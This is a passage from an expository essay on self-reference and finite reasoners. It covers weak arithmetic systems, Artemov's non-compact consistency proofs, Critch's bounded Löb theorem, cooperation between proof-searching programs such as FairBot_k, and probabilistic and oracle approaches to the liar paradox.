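The restriction on proofs is more serious. The versions in which any two numbers have a sum prove only that no contradiction arises from proofs of a restricted type, in which a general lemma cannot be proved once and then reused. Any proof can be rewritten without lemmas, but Pudlák shows that its length can increase by more than any fixed number of exponentials. Weak systems cannot prove that this rewriting always succeeds, so in them "no contradiction without lemmas" is a weaker claim than "no contradiction". Robert Solovay, building on work by Pudlák and others, showed that a system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs if it proves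 even that every number has a next one. Willard also has systems that prove their own consistency for ordinary proofs, but they drop the assumption that every number has a next one.

An agent could use such a system to trust a successor, but the proofs would be awkward and the arithmetic very limited. For instance, the agent could not prove that a program that multiplies its inputs always returns an answer.

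The systems support the artifact view up to a point. They abandon an assumption that no computer with a fixed memory satisfies, and Gödel's obstacle disappears. But the versions with addition still have infinitely many numbers, since every number has a double. These versions avoid the obstacle because the numbers they guarantee grow more slowly, not because there are finitely many of them. A reasoner with limited memory can also keep ordinary arithmetic, with all its lemmas, and use the resources needed to prove Con_T(n).

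### Does Con(PA) say too much?

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, accepts Gödel's theorem but argues that logicians misread it. Con(PA) is the sentence "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1". Since Peano arithmetic does not prove this sentence, the axioms have a model in which some number codes such a proof. That number is non-standard, like the extra positions in the models of Yablo's list, so it does not correspond to any text that anyone could write. To prove Con(PA), Peano arithmetic would have to rule out these imaginary proofs as well as the real ones, which Artemov thinks is more than consistency requires.

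Artemov instead treats consistency as an endless series of statements: the first text is not a proof of 0 = 1, the second text is not a proof of 0 = 1, and so on. A proof of a series has two parts. The "selector" is a procedure that produces a proof of the n-th statement for any given n, and the "verifier" is a proof that the procedure always works. In *Non-Compact Proofs*, Artemov (2025) compares this with a method that finds a pair of twin primes (primes that differ by 2) above any given number. If the method came with a proof that it never fails, mathematicians would accept the two together as a proof that there are infinitely many twin primes.

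Artemov's selector for Peano arithmetic builds on a theorem that Andrzej Mostowski proved in 1952. Any actual proof uses only finitely many axioms, so they all fall among the first n for some n. Peano arithmetic can define truth for formulas of the complexity needed and prove that the first n axioms lead to no contradiction, much as in Pudlák's upper bound. It can also prove that this procedure yields such a proof for every n. Artemov concludes that Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency.

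This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the individual proofs need more and more axioms as n grows. Artemov calls such a series of proofs non-compact. Elijah Gadsby observed that if a fixed finite set of axioms were enough for the whole series, Peano arithmetic could combine the proofs into a proof of the general statement. Gödel's theorem rules out such a proof when the general statement is consistency.

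Artemov's argument fits the artifact view well. Every proof that anyone could produce is finite, and Peano arithmetic can show of each one that it is not a proof of 0 = 1. It fails only on a sentence that covers them all at once. But the argument faces two difficulties, the first of which concerns the meaning of Con(PA). Applied to the ordinary numbers, Con(PA) is true exactly when no actual text is a proof of 0 = 1. Non-standard models show that the axioms of Peano arithmetic fail to exclude certain possibilities, but not that Con(PA) is about anything more than real proofs.

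The other difficulty is that a selector and a verifier are too easy to find. An argument in Pudlák's handbook chapter yields a trivial pair for any theory T that includes Peano arithmetic. Given a text, the selector checks whether it is a proof of 0 = 1 in T. If it is not, the selector writes out the check as a proof that the text is not a proof of 0 = 1. If it is, the selector adds a few lines to the text to prove the same statement, since anything follows from a contradiction. Peano arithmetic can verify that the selector always produces a proof of the required statement.

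The trivial pair exists even if T is Peano arithmetic with 0 = 1 as an extra axiom, so having such a pair is no evidence that a theory is consistent. Artemov's own selector is more informative because it uses truth definitions to show why the first n axioms lead to no contradiction. But then our confidence comes from that explanation, not from the proof's selector-and-verifier form.

Selector proofs don't remove the Löbian obstacle either. Peano arithmetic proves "if m is a proof of p, then p" for each particular m, a fact Artemov traces to a 1938 lecture by Gödel. An agent can therefore rely on any particular proof once it has that proof. But to approve a successor, it has to rely on proofs that nobody has found yet. For that it needs either □p → p, which it can't prove in general, by Löb's theorem, or □_n p → p, which takes more work to prove as n grows.

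## Löb's theorem for agents with a limit on proof length

An agent with a limit on proof length can trust its own proofs, because an ordinary system T proves □_k p → p for every sentence p and every fixed k. But the limit seems to keep the agent from benefiting from Löb's theorem, which requires □p → p. FairBot_k searches only for proofs of at most k symbols, so its code yields only □_k p → p. *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3* stopped at this point and asked whether infinity was the cause. Critch answered with a version of Löb's theorem that has explicit limits.

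### Why one fixed limit is not enough

Simply replacing □ with □_k in Löb's theorem gives a false statement: if T proves □_k p → p, then T proves p. T proves □_k p → p for every sentence p, including "0 = 1", so if the statement were true, T would also prove 0 = 1.

FairBot_k's source code makes it cooperate if a short enough proof exists. This holds for the same reason at k = 1,000 as at k = 10^100, so one short proof covers every k. No such general proof exists for "0 = 1", because the statement "for every k, no proof of up to k symbols ends in a contradiction" is Con(T), which a consistent T cannot prove.

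Critch's theorem therefore starts from a general statement about all k. It also replaces the sentence p with a formula p(k), because FairBot_k's text contains the number k, and so does any sentence about it. According to *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, if p did not depend on k, Critch could have given a fairly quick proof by citing Pudlák's earlier work on bounded consistency.

### The theorem

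In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) assumes a formal system S that can describe every computable function, write a number k in about log₂ k symbols, and abbreviate long expressions. Proof length means the number of symbols, not lines, because a single line can be too long for any computer to store.

Checking a proof inside S takes more symbols than the proof itself, and the proof-expansion function E bounds how many. If a sentence φ has a proof of k symbols, S can prove "φ has a proof of at most k symbols" in at most E(k) symbols. S must also prove the general form of this, □_k φ → □_E(k) □_k φ, which is the bounded counterpart of □s → □□s in Löb's original proof.

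Now let p(k) be a formula, and let f be a computable function that grows faster than E(c log k), whatever the constant c. Suppose S proves

"for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)".

Then there is a number k̂ for which S proves

"for every k greater than k̂, p(k)".

The condition on f is mild. Critch expects E(k) to be roughly proportional to k for realistic proof checkers, since checking a line mostly means comparing strings of symbols. Then f only has to grow faster than log k, which FairBot_k satisfies because its f(k) = k. Even if E(k) were k^10, E(log k) would be only about 10^25 for k = 10^100.

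Critch published the theorem in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019). The estimate of E remained an assumption until *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proved it for one concrete system, Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols for "cooperate" and "defect". The paper shows that E grows at most like a fixed power of k, which is enough for the theorem. Lean has checked the argument in a formalization of about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents.

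### The proof, with its lengths

The proof follows Löb's and counts the symbols at each step. It begins with a self-referring formula, constructed using Critch's parametric version of the diagonal lemma. This version leaves the variable k free in the formula, so one construction produces a self-referring sentence for every k.

Three facts about S do the accounting, and S can prove all of them.

- A proof of p → q with a symbols and a proof of p with b symbols combine into a proof of q with a + b symbols, plus a constant.
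- If S proves "for every k, φ(k)" in N symbols, it proves φ(k) for any particular k in about 2N + log k symbols. The log k symbols are for writing the number k.
- If φ has a proof of at most k symbols, S can verify this in at most E(k) symbols.

Let g be a function that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). The parametric diagonal lemma gives a formula ψ(k) that S proves equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)".

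1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. The equivalence has a proof of about log k symbols for each k, apart from a constant. Together they give a proof of □_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k), and it is only slightly longer than g(k).
2. S can verify the supposed proof of ψ(k), so □_g(k) ψ(k) also has a proof, of at most E(g(k)) symbols.
3. Combining the two gives a proof of p(k) with about g(k) + E(g(k)) symbols. If k is large enough, this is less than f(k).
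4. By assumption □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), so p(k) holds. S has now proved □_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k) for all large k.
5. But that is equivalent to ψ(k). So S proves "ψ(k) for all large k", in some fixed number N of symbols.
6. For each particular large k, ψ(k) therefore has a proof of about 2N + log k symbols. Once k is large enough, this is less than g(k), so □_g(k) ψ(k) holds. By step 4, so does p(k).

The size of k matters in steps 3 and 6. In step 3 the verified proof must fit within f(k), and in step 6 the argument itself must fit within g(k). Both conditions hold for every k above the threshold k̂.

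Suppose, for example, that f(k) = k and E(n) = 10n. If we let g(k) = k/20, the proof in step 3 has about k/20 + k/2 symbols, which is well under k. Step 6 requires 2N + log k to be less than k/20, so k̂ is about 40N.

### FairBot_k and IndignationBot_k

Let p(k) be "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot_k finds it and cooperates. S can prove this for all k at once from the source code, so the theorem applies with f(k) = k. For every k above the threshold, two copies of FairBot_k cooperate and receive $2 each, instead of the $1 each they would get if both defected.

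Most people expect the agents to defect. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all gave the wrong answer at first or an invalid argument for the right one. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put the question to about 100 computer science students and academics. After five minutes of small-group discussion, around 95 per cent predicted defection.

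The proof is a general argument about all large k, and the version for a particular k is longer only by the digits of k. If the general argument for p(k) takes a million symbols, the copies with k = 10^100 can find a proof of about two million symbols, including only a few hundred to write down 10^100. The usual reason for expecting the proof to be too long for any limit is that each copy seems to need a proof that the other finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on, but the actual proof doesn't follow these nested searches.

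IndignationBot_k defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that "if IndignationBot_k cooperates, its opponent defects". Let p(k) now be "IndignationBot_k defects against CooperateBot". As in the version without a limit, adding a few lines, c symbols in total, to a proof of p(k) gives a proof of the statement IndignationBot_k searches for. If the proof of p(k) has at most k − c symbols, the longer proof is within the limit. The theorem therefore applies with f(k) = k − c, and for large k IndignationBot_k defects against CooperateBot.

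Critch announced this result in Part 4, but the 2022 paper contradicts it. That paper calls the same program DIMCID and includes its match against CooperateBot as an exercise marked "easy", with mutual cooperation as the answer. Duclaux and colleagues prove that this answer is wrong when k is large enough, because the program then defects against every opponent, as the version without a limit does.

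The results differ when k is small. A program that searches for proofs of up to ten symbols finds none, not even a proof that CooperateBot cooperates, so it takes its default action. The table shows several matches for large and small k, with payoffs in the same order as the players. CupodBot_k, another program from the 2022 paper, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

| Match | k too small to prove anything | k above the threshold |
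|---|---|---|
| FairBot_k and FairBot_k | both defect ($1, $1) | both cooperate ($2, $2) |
| FairBot_k and CooperateBot | FairBot_k defects ($3, $0) | both cooperate ($2, $2) |
| IndignationBot_k and CooperateBot | both cooperate ($2, $2) | IndignationBot_k defects ($3, $0) |
| CupodBot_k and CupodBot_k | both cooperate ($2, $2) | both defect ($1, $1) |

CupodBot_k looks friendlier than FairBot_k because it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Yet when k is large, it defects against itself, since a proof that it defects would make it defect.

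With a small k, the programs in the table do what a casual reader of their code would expect. The strange behaviour appears only when k is above some threshold, which is the third of the four possible outcomes of restating a result with a limit. Because finite programs show the behaviour, Löb's theorem is not an artifact in the way that the spare room in Hilbert's hotel is. How much it matters for programs that anyone will run depends on how large the threshold is.

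### Opponents with different programs and different limits

Two programs can cooperate without Löb's theorem. In 2004, the economist and computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates if its opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. But adding a comment to one copy's code makes both copies defect. FairBot_k's choice instead depends only on what it can prove about its opponent's behaviour, so it can cooperate with a program written in another programming language.

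Giving the two agents different limits creates a further problem. The text of FairBot_n contains the number n, so every sentence about it has at least log n symbols. If m is less than log n, FairBot_m can't write down the sentence it needs to prove. Critch solves this by letting the limit increase with the length of the opponent's text. An agent A_k is "G-fair" if S can prove that A_k cooperates whenever there is a proof, of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols, that its opponent cooperates with it, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's text and G is an increasing function.

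The robust cooperation theorem has three conditions:

- E(c log k) grows more slowly than k, whatever the constant c.
- Some function f grows faster than E(c log k) but more slowly than k.
- G(ℓ) is greater than 6f(2^ℓ) for every ℓ.

Then for any two G-fair agents A_k and B_k, there is a number r such that A_m and B_n cooperate with each other whenever m and n are both greater than r. The proof applies the bounded Löb theorem to the statement "for all m and n greater than k, A_m and B_n cooperate".

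The function f can grow slowly enough to offset the term 2^ℓ in the last condition. If E(k) is proportional to k, we can choose f(k) = (log k)², so f(2^ℓ) = ℓ² and G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is enough. For an opponent with a text of 1,000 characters, the extra allowance is seven million symbols.

FairBot_k with this allowance is G-fair, and nobody can exploit it. It cooperates only if it has a proof that its opponent cooperates too, so as long as S proves only truths, it never receives $0 while its opponent gets $3. An opponent that switches to defection therefore gets at most $1 instead of $2. However, r depends on the pair of programs, so no single limit guarantees cooperation with every fair opponent. Critch and colleagues also point out that FairBot_k must be able to verify its opponent's cooperation. It defects against a program whose code is too tangled to analyse within the limit, even if that program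 would have cooperated.

These theorems assume that each agent can read the other's complete source code. Duclaux and colleagues relax this assumption in simulations with eight programs. Two of these are FairBot_k and CupodBot_k, for which they use the outcomes at large k. Each program has partial information about which opponent it faces, and programs with higher payoffs become more common. In one series, a program cooperates if the probability that its opponent is one it would cooperate with is at least 80 per cent. When the information removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48 per cent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty reached full cooperation only with complete information.

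### Could the threshold be a non-standard number?

In *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, Stevens (July 2016) accepted that the theorem might well be true but doubted that it applies to real agents. Peano arithmetic has non-standard models with extra numbers, and no agent that reasons in first-order logic can rule these models out. Stevens argued that if FairBot_k works in such a model, the threshold k̂ might be one of the extra numbers. The theorem would then not cover any ordinary k. From our point of view the proof of cooperation would be infinitely long, and two actual copies of FairBot_k would never find it.

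The objection fails because of where k̂ appears in the theorem. The words "there is a number k̂" come before "S proves", outside the sentence that S proves. They are a claim in ordinary mathematics about an ordinary number, which we could write out in digits and put into a proof in S. Stevens's own statement of the theorem has k̂ in the same place. The difficulty arises only when Stevens reinterprets the whole statement, including "S proves", within a non-standard model, where "S proves" then covers imaginary proofs of non-standard length. But FairBot_k goes through actual texts and checks their symbols, rather than working in a model.

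Critch's proof also shows where k̂ comes from. It is a number above which certain explicit functions of k are larger than others. For example, g(k) must be larger than 2N + log k, where N is the length of a proof that someone could write out.

Stevens's worry would be more serious if the theorem were weaker and S proved only the sentence "there is a k̂ such that p(k) holds for every larger k". In a non-standard model, every such k̂ could be non-standard. Even so, if S proves only truths about the ordinary numbers, as almost all logicians believe of Peano arithmetic, then some ordinary k̂ would have the required property.

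### How large is the threshold?

Although k̂ is an ordinary number, it could still be too large to matter, and nobody has published a value for it. In 2022 Critch and colleagues listed as open problems finding a version of the theorem that tracks all the proof lengths and writing a program that calculates the k needed for any match. Duclaux and colleagues prove that their thresholds exist but don't compute them. They note that a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves. So FairBot_k defects against itself at least until k exceeds the length of the sentence "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k", which has to describe the program.

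From the steps of the proof, we can roughly estimate how large k has to be for the argument to work. The table shows how this estimate depends on the length N of the argument when written out in S and on the proof-expansion function E.

| Length N of the argument | E(n) = 10n | E(n) = n² | E(n) = n³ | E(n) = n^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 symbols | 400,000 | 4 × 10^8 | 8 × 10^12 | 10^43 |
| 1 million symbols | 40 million | 4 × 10^12 | 8 × 10^18 | 10^63 |

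Both values of N are guesses, and a shorter proof might make the copies cooperate at a smaller k. But the table shows that the threshold depends heavily on how efficiently S can check its own proofs. If Critch's assumption that E is proportional to k is right, the threshold is probably modest, and computers already check longer proofs.

A large k need not make the search long, because FairBot_k stops as soon as it finds a proof. The main obstacle is finding one. The program in the 2022 paper tries every possible text in a 100-character alphabet, starting with the shortest. It would have to try about 10^20,000 texts before reaching a proof of 10,000 characters. Duclaux and colleagues consider such a search impractical, so they prove what the programs would do instead of running them.

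But the theorem holds whatever the order of the search. Critch and colleagues point out that if the program tries the right proof first, both copies cooperate within a fraction of a second. They conjecture that an ordinary computer could finish the match with a good search method, and list this as another open problem. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, mentions an automated pipeline that writes proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs in Lean. That makes the conjecture more plausible, although a proof in Lean about FairBot_k is not yet a proof in the system that FairBot_k searches.

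Trying a likely proof first helps only when there is a proof to find. Against DefectBot, a program that always defects, FairBot_k has to check every text of up to k symbols before it stops. With k = 400,000 there are about 10^800,000 of them. A practical agent would stop after a fixed time, but then it would no longer be FairBot_k. The theorem assumes that the agent cooperates whenever there is a proof of at most k symbols, and an agent that stops early might miss one. Its designer would have to show that its search reliably finds the kind of proof the argument needs. That may well be possible, but nobody seems to have done it.

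If searching for a proof costs even a little, a pair of FairBots is no longer an equilibrium between the people who choose the programs. Suppose that each search costs 10 cents. Two copies of FairBot_k then get $1.90 each, but a player who expects to face FairBot_k can get $2 by choosing CooperateBot, which doesn't search. Everyone choosing CooperateBot isn't an equilibrium either, because a player who switches to DefectBot gets $3.

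### Searches that fail

In the matches so far, each program needs a proof that something happens if a search succeeds. The theorem is less useful for programs that need a proof that another program's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with AntiBot, a program that searches for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

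If AntiBot found such a proof, it would cooperate, and S would have proved something false. So if S proves only truths, there is no such proof, and AntiBot defects. The sentence "AntiBot defects against itself" is then true but has no proof of at most k symbols, like Parikh's bounded version of Gödel's sentence. S therefore cannot always show within k symbols that a search with limit k fails.

This matters for PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. This lets it exploit CooperateBot, which FairBot does not do. With no limit on proof length, PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate with each other. To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to show that FairBot's proof search fails, which it does in a stronger theory that includes the consistency of Peano arithmetic.

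Duclaux and colleagues prove that when PrudentBot_k and FairBot_k have the same limit k, both cooperate if there is a proof of at most k symbols that FairBot_k's search fails, and both defect otherwise. If there is such a proof, then S can also prove Con_S(n) in about n symbols for an n close to k, but whether S can do that is an open question. For Peano arithmetic, the known upper bound on the length of a proof of Con_S(n) is only polynomial in n. So PrudentBot_k could probably find the proof that FairBot_k's search fails if it had a polynomially larger limit for this one search, but with equal limits it may behave differently from the ideal agent.

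The match between FairBot_k and CupodBot_k posed a similar problem. In 2022 Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot_k defects and CupodBot_k cooperates when k is large. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in either program's code turns it into the other, and they considered an argument from this symmetry. They regarded the argument as incomplete because the swap doesn't also change the words in the proof checker.

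Duclaux and colleagues completed it by designing the proof system around the symmetry. Its axioms state that the two actions are the numbers 0 and 1, but not which is which. Swapping the actions throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length, so FairBot_k and CupodBot_k always take opposite actions against each other. FairBot_k never cooperates with a program that defects, so it must be the one that defects. This holds for every k, which makes it a case of the second of the four outcomes.

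### Reasoners that don't use formal proofs

In Part 4, Critch suspects that Löb's theorem is an example of a more general process that finds fixed points, and that this process could also occur outside formal logic, even in neural networks designed for abstract reasoning. Critch admits that this conjecture is much harder to make precise than the theorem.

According to Critch and colleagues, the proof requires a reasoner that can represent numbers and computable functions, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and think about such derivations and the resources they use. They don't expect the theorems to apply to agents that lack even one of these abilities. But they argue that a general reasoner would probably have all three, because adding a missing one would let it draw more conclusions.

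These abilities may not be enough. The proof also relies on every step being valid and on S being able to verify any proof with a known amount of work. A less formal reasoner that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has only about one chance in 23,000 of completing a 1,000-step argument without a mistake. It might still reach the conclusion by a much shorter argument, such as "each of us will cooperate on seeing that the other will, and we can both see this". Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions signing a document with roughly this content after inspecting each other's policies and staff. The theorem cannot settle whether an argument that short can justify the conclusion or only persuade people who already want to cooperate.

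They also prove a result for agents that act at random but still reach their conclusions about each other by formal proof. Each agent looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. For large k, two such agents both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 98 per cent if q is 99 per cent.

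## Graded truth and probability: an idealization that removes the paradox

The liar paradox idealizes only precision, yet its two truth values form the coarsest possible scale of truth. A finer scale can remove the paradox. This suggests that unlimited precision isn't the cause, because if it were, a finer scale should leave the paradox in place or make it worse.

### A sentence that is half true

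In the 1920s the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz developed logics with more than two truth values, including one that allows every number from 0 (entirely untrue) to 1 (entirely true). As before, "not" turns a value x into 1 − x. The liar's value must satisfy x = 1 − x, which is now possible with x = 1/2.

Suppose a reasoner has only the k + 1 equally spaced values 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. These include 1/2 only if k is even. The table shows the smallest mismatch the reasoner can achieve, where the mismatch is the difference between the value the reasoner gives the liar and the value the liar's rule then returns.

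| Number of values | k | Best value for the liar | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1/3 or 2/3 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 10 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 256 (one byte) | 255 | 127/255 or 128/255 | 0.004 |

The strict contradiction returns for every odd k, but the mismatch is only 1/k. A reasoner with 256 degrees of truth cannot give the liar sentence a consistent value, but it can get within half a per cent of a consistent value.

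Half-truth also resolves paradoxes related to the liar. In a loop with an odd number of sentences, where each is the claim that the next is untrue, every sentence can have the value 1/2. In Yablo's endless list, if a claim about all later sentences is as true as its least true instance, the only consistent assignment gives every sentence the value 1/2.

### Why continuous rules always have a fixed point

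Three values are enough for the liar, but not for every self-referring sentence. By a common convention in logics with degrees of truth, "very" squares a value, so the truth value x of "This sentence is not very true" must satisfy x = 1 − x². The solution between 0 and 1 is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. It is irrational, so it lies in the continuum of truth values but not in any grid of equally spaced fractions.

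A theorem that L. E. J. Brouwer published around 1911 guarantees such solutions in general. Any continuous rule that maps an interval, a square, a cube or a higher-dimensional cube into itself has a fixed point. For a single sentence the proof is short. Let f(x) be the value that the sentence's rule returns for x. Since f(x) lies between 0 and 1, the difference f(x) − x cannot be negative at x = 0 or positive at x = 1. The difference changes continuously, so it is zero somewhere. For n sentences about one another, the n values are the coordinates of a point in an n-dimensional cube, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees that some point gives all the sentences consistent values.

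The diagonal argument in Lawvere's theorem constructs a row missing from the table only if it uses a rule without a fixed point. Every continuous rule from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point, so the argument does not work with these rules.

A finite reasoner can still find a truth value that nearly satisfies the rule. Suppose the output of a rule f changes at most L times as fast as its input. Then f(x) − x passes through zero somewhere between two neighbouring grid points, and the mismatch at the nearer one is at most (L + 1)/(2k). For the liar, L is 1 and the bound is 1/k, as in the table. For "not very true", L is 2, and a scale with k = 255 has a value with a mismatch of at most 0.006.

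A fixed point is guaranteed only when the rule is continuous. The rule for "The truth value of this sentence is less than 1/2" returns 1 for every x below 1/2 and 0 for every other x, so it has no fixed point. This sentence is as paradoxical with a continuum of truth values as the liar is with two. Anyone who wants to solve the paradoxes with degrees of truth has to explain why we cannot state such a sharp threshold, even though this example states one.

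### The chaotic liar

In the early 1990s the philosophers Patrick Grim and Gary Mar treated self-referring sentences as instructions for revising an estimate. We start with some value and repeatedly apply the sentence's rule, each time to the previous result. For the plain liar, an estimate of 0.3 becomes 0.7, then 0.3, and so on forever.

Their "chaotic liar" is the sentence "This sentence is as true as it is false". If "A is as true as B" has the value 1 minus the difference between the two, an estimate x of the sentence's truth value is revised to 1 − |x − (1 − x)|. This equals 2x for x up to 1/2 and 2 − 2x above that. It is called the "tent map", after the shape of its graph, and is a standard example of chaos. The sentence isn't paradoxical, since both 0 and 2/3 are consistent values. But each revision doubles small differences, so two estimates that start a millionth apart are unrelated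 after about 20 revisions.

Grim and Mar also studied pairs of sentences that refer to each other. They coloured each pair of starting values by how many revisions it took to cross a chosen threshold, and the images showed fractal detail.

The table follows the chaotic liar from exactly 0.3 and from 77/256, which is 0.3 rounded to eight binary digits.

| Revision | From exactly 0.3 | From 77/256 |
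|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.301 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.602 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.797 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.406 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.813 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.375 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 0 |

Both columns start the same way, but the rounded estimate reaches 1 after eight revisions and 0 after nine, then stays at 0. Each doubling uses up one binary digit, and 77/256 has only eight. An ordinary 64-bit computer number has more digits, so its version of 0.3 takes 55 revisions to reach 0.

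The exact value soon alternates between 0.8 and 0.4, so it isn't chaotic either. Every fraction leads to a cycle like this or to a fixed point. Only an irrational starting value goes on forever without repeating, and no finite reasoner can store all its digits. With finitely many values, one must eventually recur, and the sequence repeats from then on. Endless chaos is therefore an artifact of infinite precision. A finite reasoner sees only the beginning of it, and as with the levels of the Koch curve, more precision adds little, because each extra binary digit gives only one more revision.

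The plain liar's oscillation is not an artifact. An estimate x other than 1/2 alternates between x and 1 − x at every level of precision, including the coarsest, where it alternates between true and untrue. This is the second of the four outcomes. But the oscillation comes from the method of revision, not from the lack of a solution. If we instead average the old and new values at each revision, we reach 1/2 in one step.

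### The liar spread out in time

Fraser, Solé and De las Cuevas (2021), in *Why Can the Brain (and Not a Computer) Make Sense of the Liar Paradox?*, use this kind of alternation to explain how people can think about the liar. They assume that no brain state can be an awareness of both a statement and its negation, yet anyone who follows the paradox becomes aware of both.

The "Strange Loop Model" divides the relevant part of the brain into two modules. One holds whatever the person is currently aware of. The other applies a rule of inference to it and sends back the result, which becomes the next thing the person is aware of. One example is a version of Tarski's argument in twelve steps. At step 9 the person concludes that a certain sentence is not in the set of true sentences, at step 10 the person concludes that it is, and at step 11 the person remembers having concluded both. The brain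 never has to be in two incompatible states at the same time.

The model needs only two truth values and finitely many steps, so it suits a finite reasoner. But it explains how a physical system can represent a contradiction, not how to avoid one. Fraser and colleagues concede this, and accept that a contradiction removed by adding time labels will reappear at a higher level. (For example, "This sentence is untrue at every time" is no easier to evaluate than the liar.)

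Their contrast with computers is less convincing. They say that computers get caught in endless loops, whereas distractions and the brain's instability interrupt a person's train of thought. But a program can also store "true at step 9, untrue at step 10", and a timer can interrupt it. Both ways of coping with the liar also occur in electronic circuits. An inverter turns a high voltage into a low one and vice versa. If we connect a simple inverter's output to its own input, the voltage typically settles about halfway. If we connect three in a ring, like the paradoxical loop of three sentences, the voltages oscillate, and chip makers use such rings as test circuits.

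### Truth up to an infinitesimal error

It is not obvious what it means for a sentence to be half true. Probabilities have a clearer meaning because we can read them as betting odds. They can also handle sharp thresholds.

Tarski's theorem rules out a system that defines truth for its own sentences. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a system can come very close by assigning probabilities to its sentences. Their system has a symbol for the probability it assigns to each of its own sentences. They proved that these probabilities can obey the usual laws of probability and a reflection principle: if the probability of a sentence lies strictly between a and b, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does.

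If the sentence "My probability is less than 1/2" had a probability below 1/2, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore to the sentence itself. If the sentence had a probability above 1/2, the system would assign probability 1 to its being false, so the sentence would have probability 0. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly 1/2. This value causes no contradiction, because the principle does not require certainty about which side of a boundary a probability is on when the probability equals that boundary.

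The system loses full accuracy about its own probabilities, as the sentence "My probability is less than 1" shows. By the same reasoning, this sentence must have probability 1. The system therefore assigns probability 1 to the claim that the sentence's probability is less than 1. By the reflection principle, it also assigns probability 1 to the claims that this probability is more than 0.99, more than 0.999, and so on. Together, these claims imply that the probability falls short of 1 by an infinitesimal, a positive amount smaller than every ordinary fraction. The probability is in fact exactly 1, but no measurement with a finite error could reveal the mistake.

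The main idealization is that the system assigns probabilities to all sentences and respects every logical connection between them. No algorithm can do this, because it would have to separate the provable sentences from the disprovable ones, which a diagonal argument shows no algorithm can do. But an algorithm can find probabilities for a finite list of sentences that are consistent with the simple logical connections among them and accurate to within some fixed error. The theorem guarantees that such probabilities exist, so a program that tries finer and finer grids of values will find them. This approximation still solves the liar paradox, with a small ordinary error instead of an infinitesimal one.

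Probabilities do not prevent every strange result of self-reference. Fallenstein and Soares ask whether the difficulties of agents that trust their successors might be "mere artifacts" of formal proof. They conclude that a probabilistic system is subject to the procrastination paradox, in which every agent trusts a successor to press a button and nobody ever presses it, in almost the same form as systems that rely on proofs.

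### Oracles that toss a coin

If an oracle gave programs definite predictions of their own output, a program could request its prediction and then output the opposite. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano described a "reflective oracle", which avoids this by sometimes answering at random.

The oracle answers questions of the form "Does this machine output 1 with a probability greater than p?", where the machine can toss coins and consult the same oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

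*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) analyses a "liar" machine that obtains its own description and asks an oracle whether it will output 1 with a probability greater than 1/2. The machine outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no, so an oracle that always gives the same answer is wrong. The only consistent possibility is that the oracle tosses a fair coin, which makes the probability of outputting 1 exactly 1/2. If the machine asks about 0.9 instead, the oracle has to answer yes 10 per cent of the time, so that the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.9.

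The rule for the liar machine returns 1 below the threshold and 0 above it. Allowing every value from 0 to 1 at the threshold itself removes the sharp jump that defeats degrees of truth. Shizuo Kakutani extended Brouwer's theorem to rules that allow a range of values. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem to prove that a single oracle can be consistent about all machines together.

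Such an oracle does not solve the halting problem. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle may answer as if the machine's probability of outputting 1 were any number from 0.3 to 0.5, and its answers do not reveal that the machine sometimes fails to stop.

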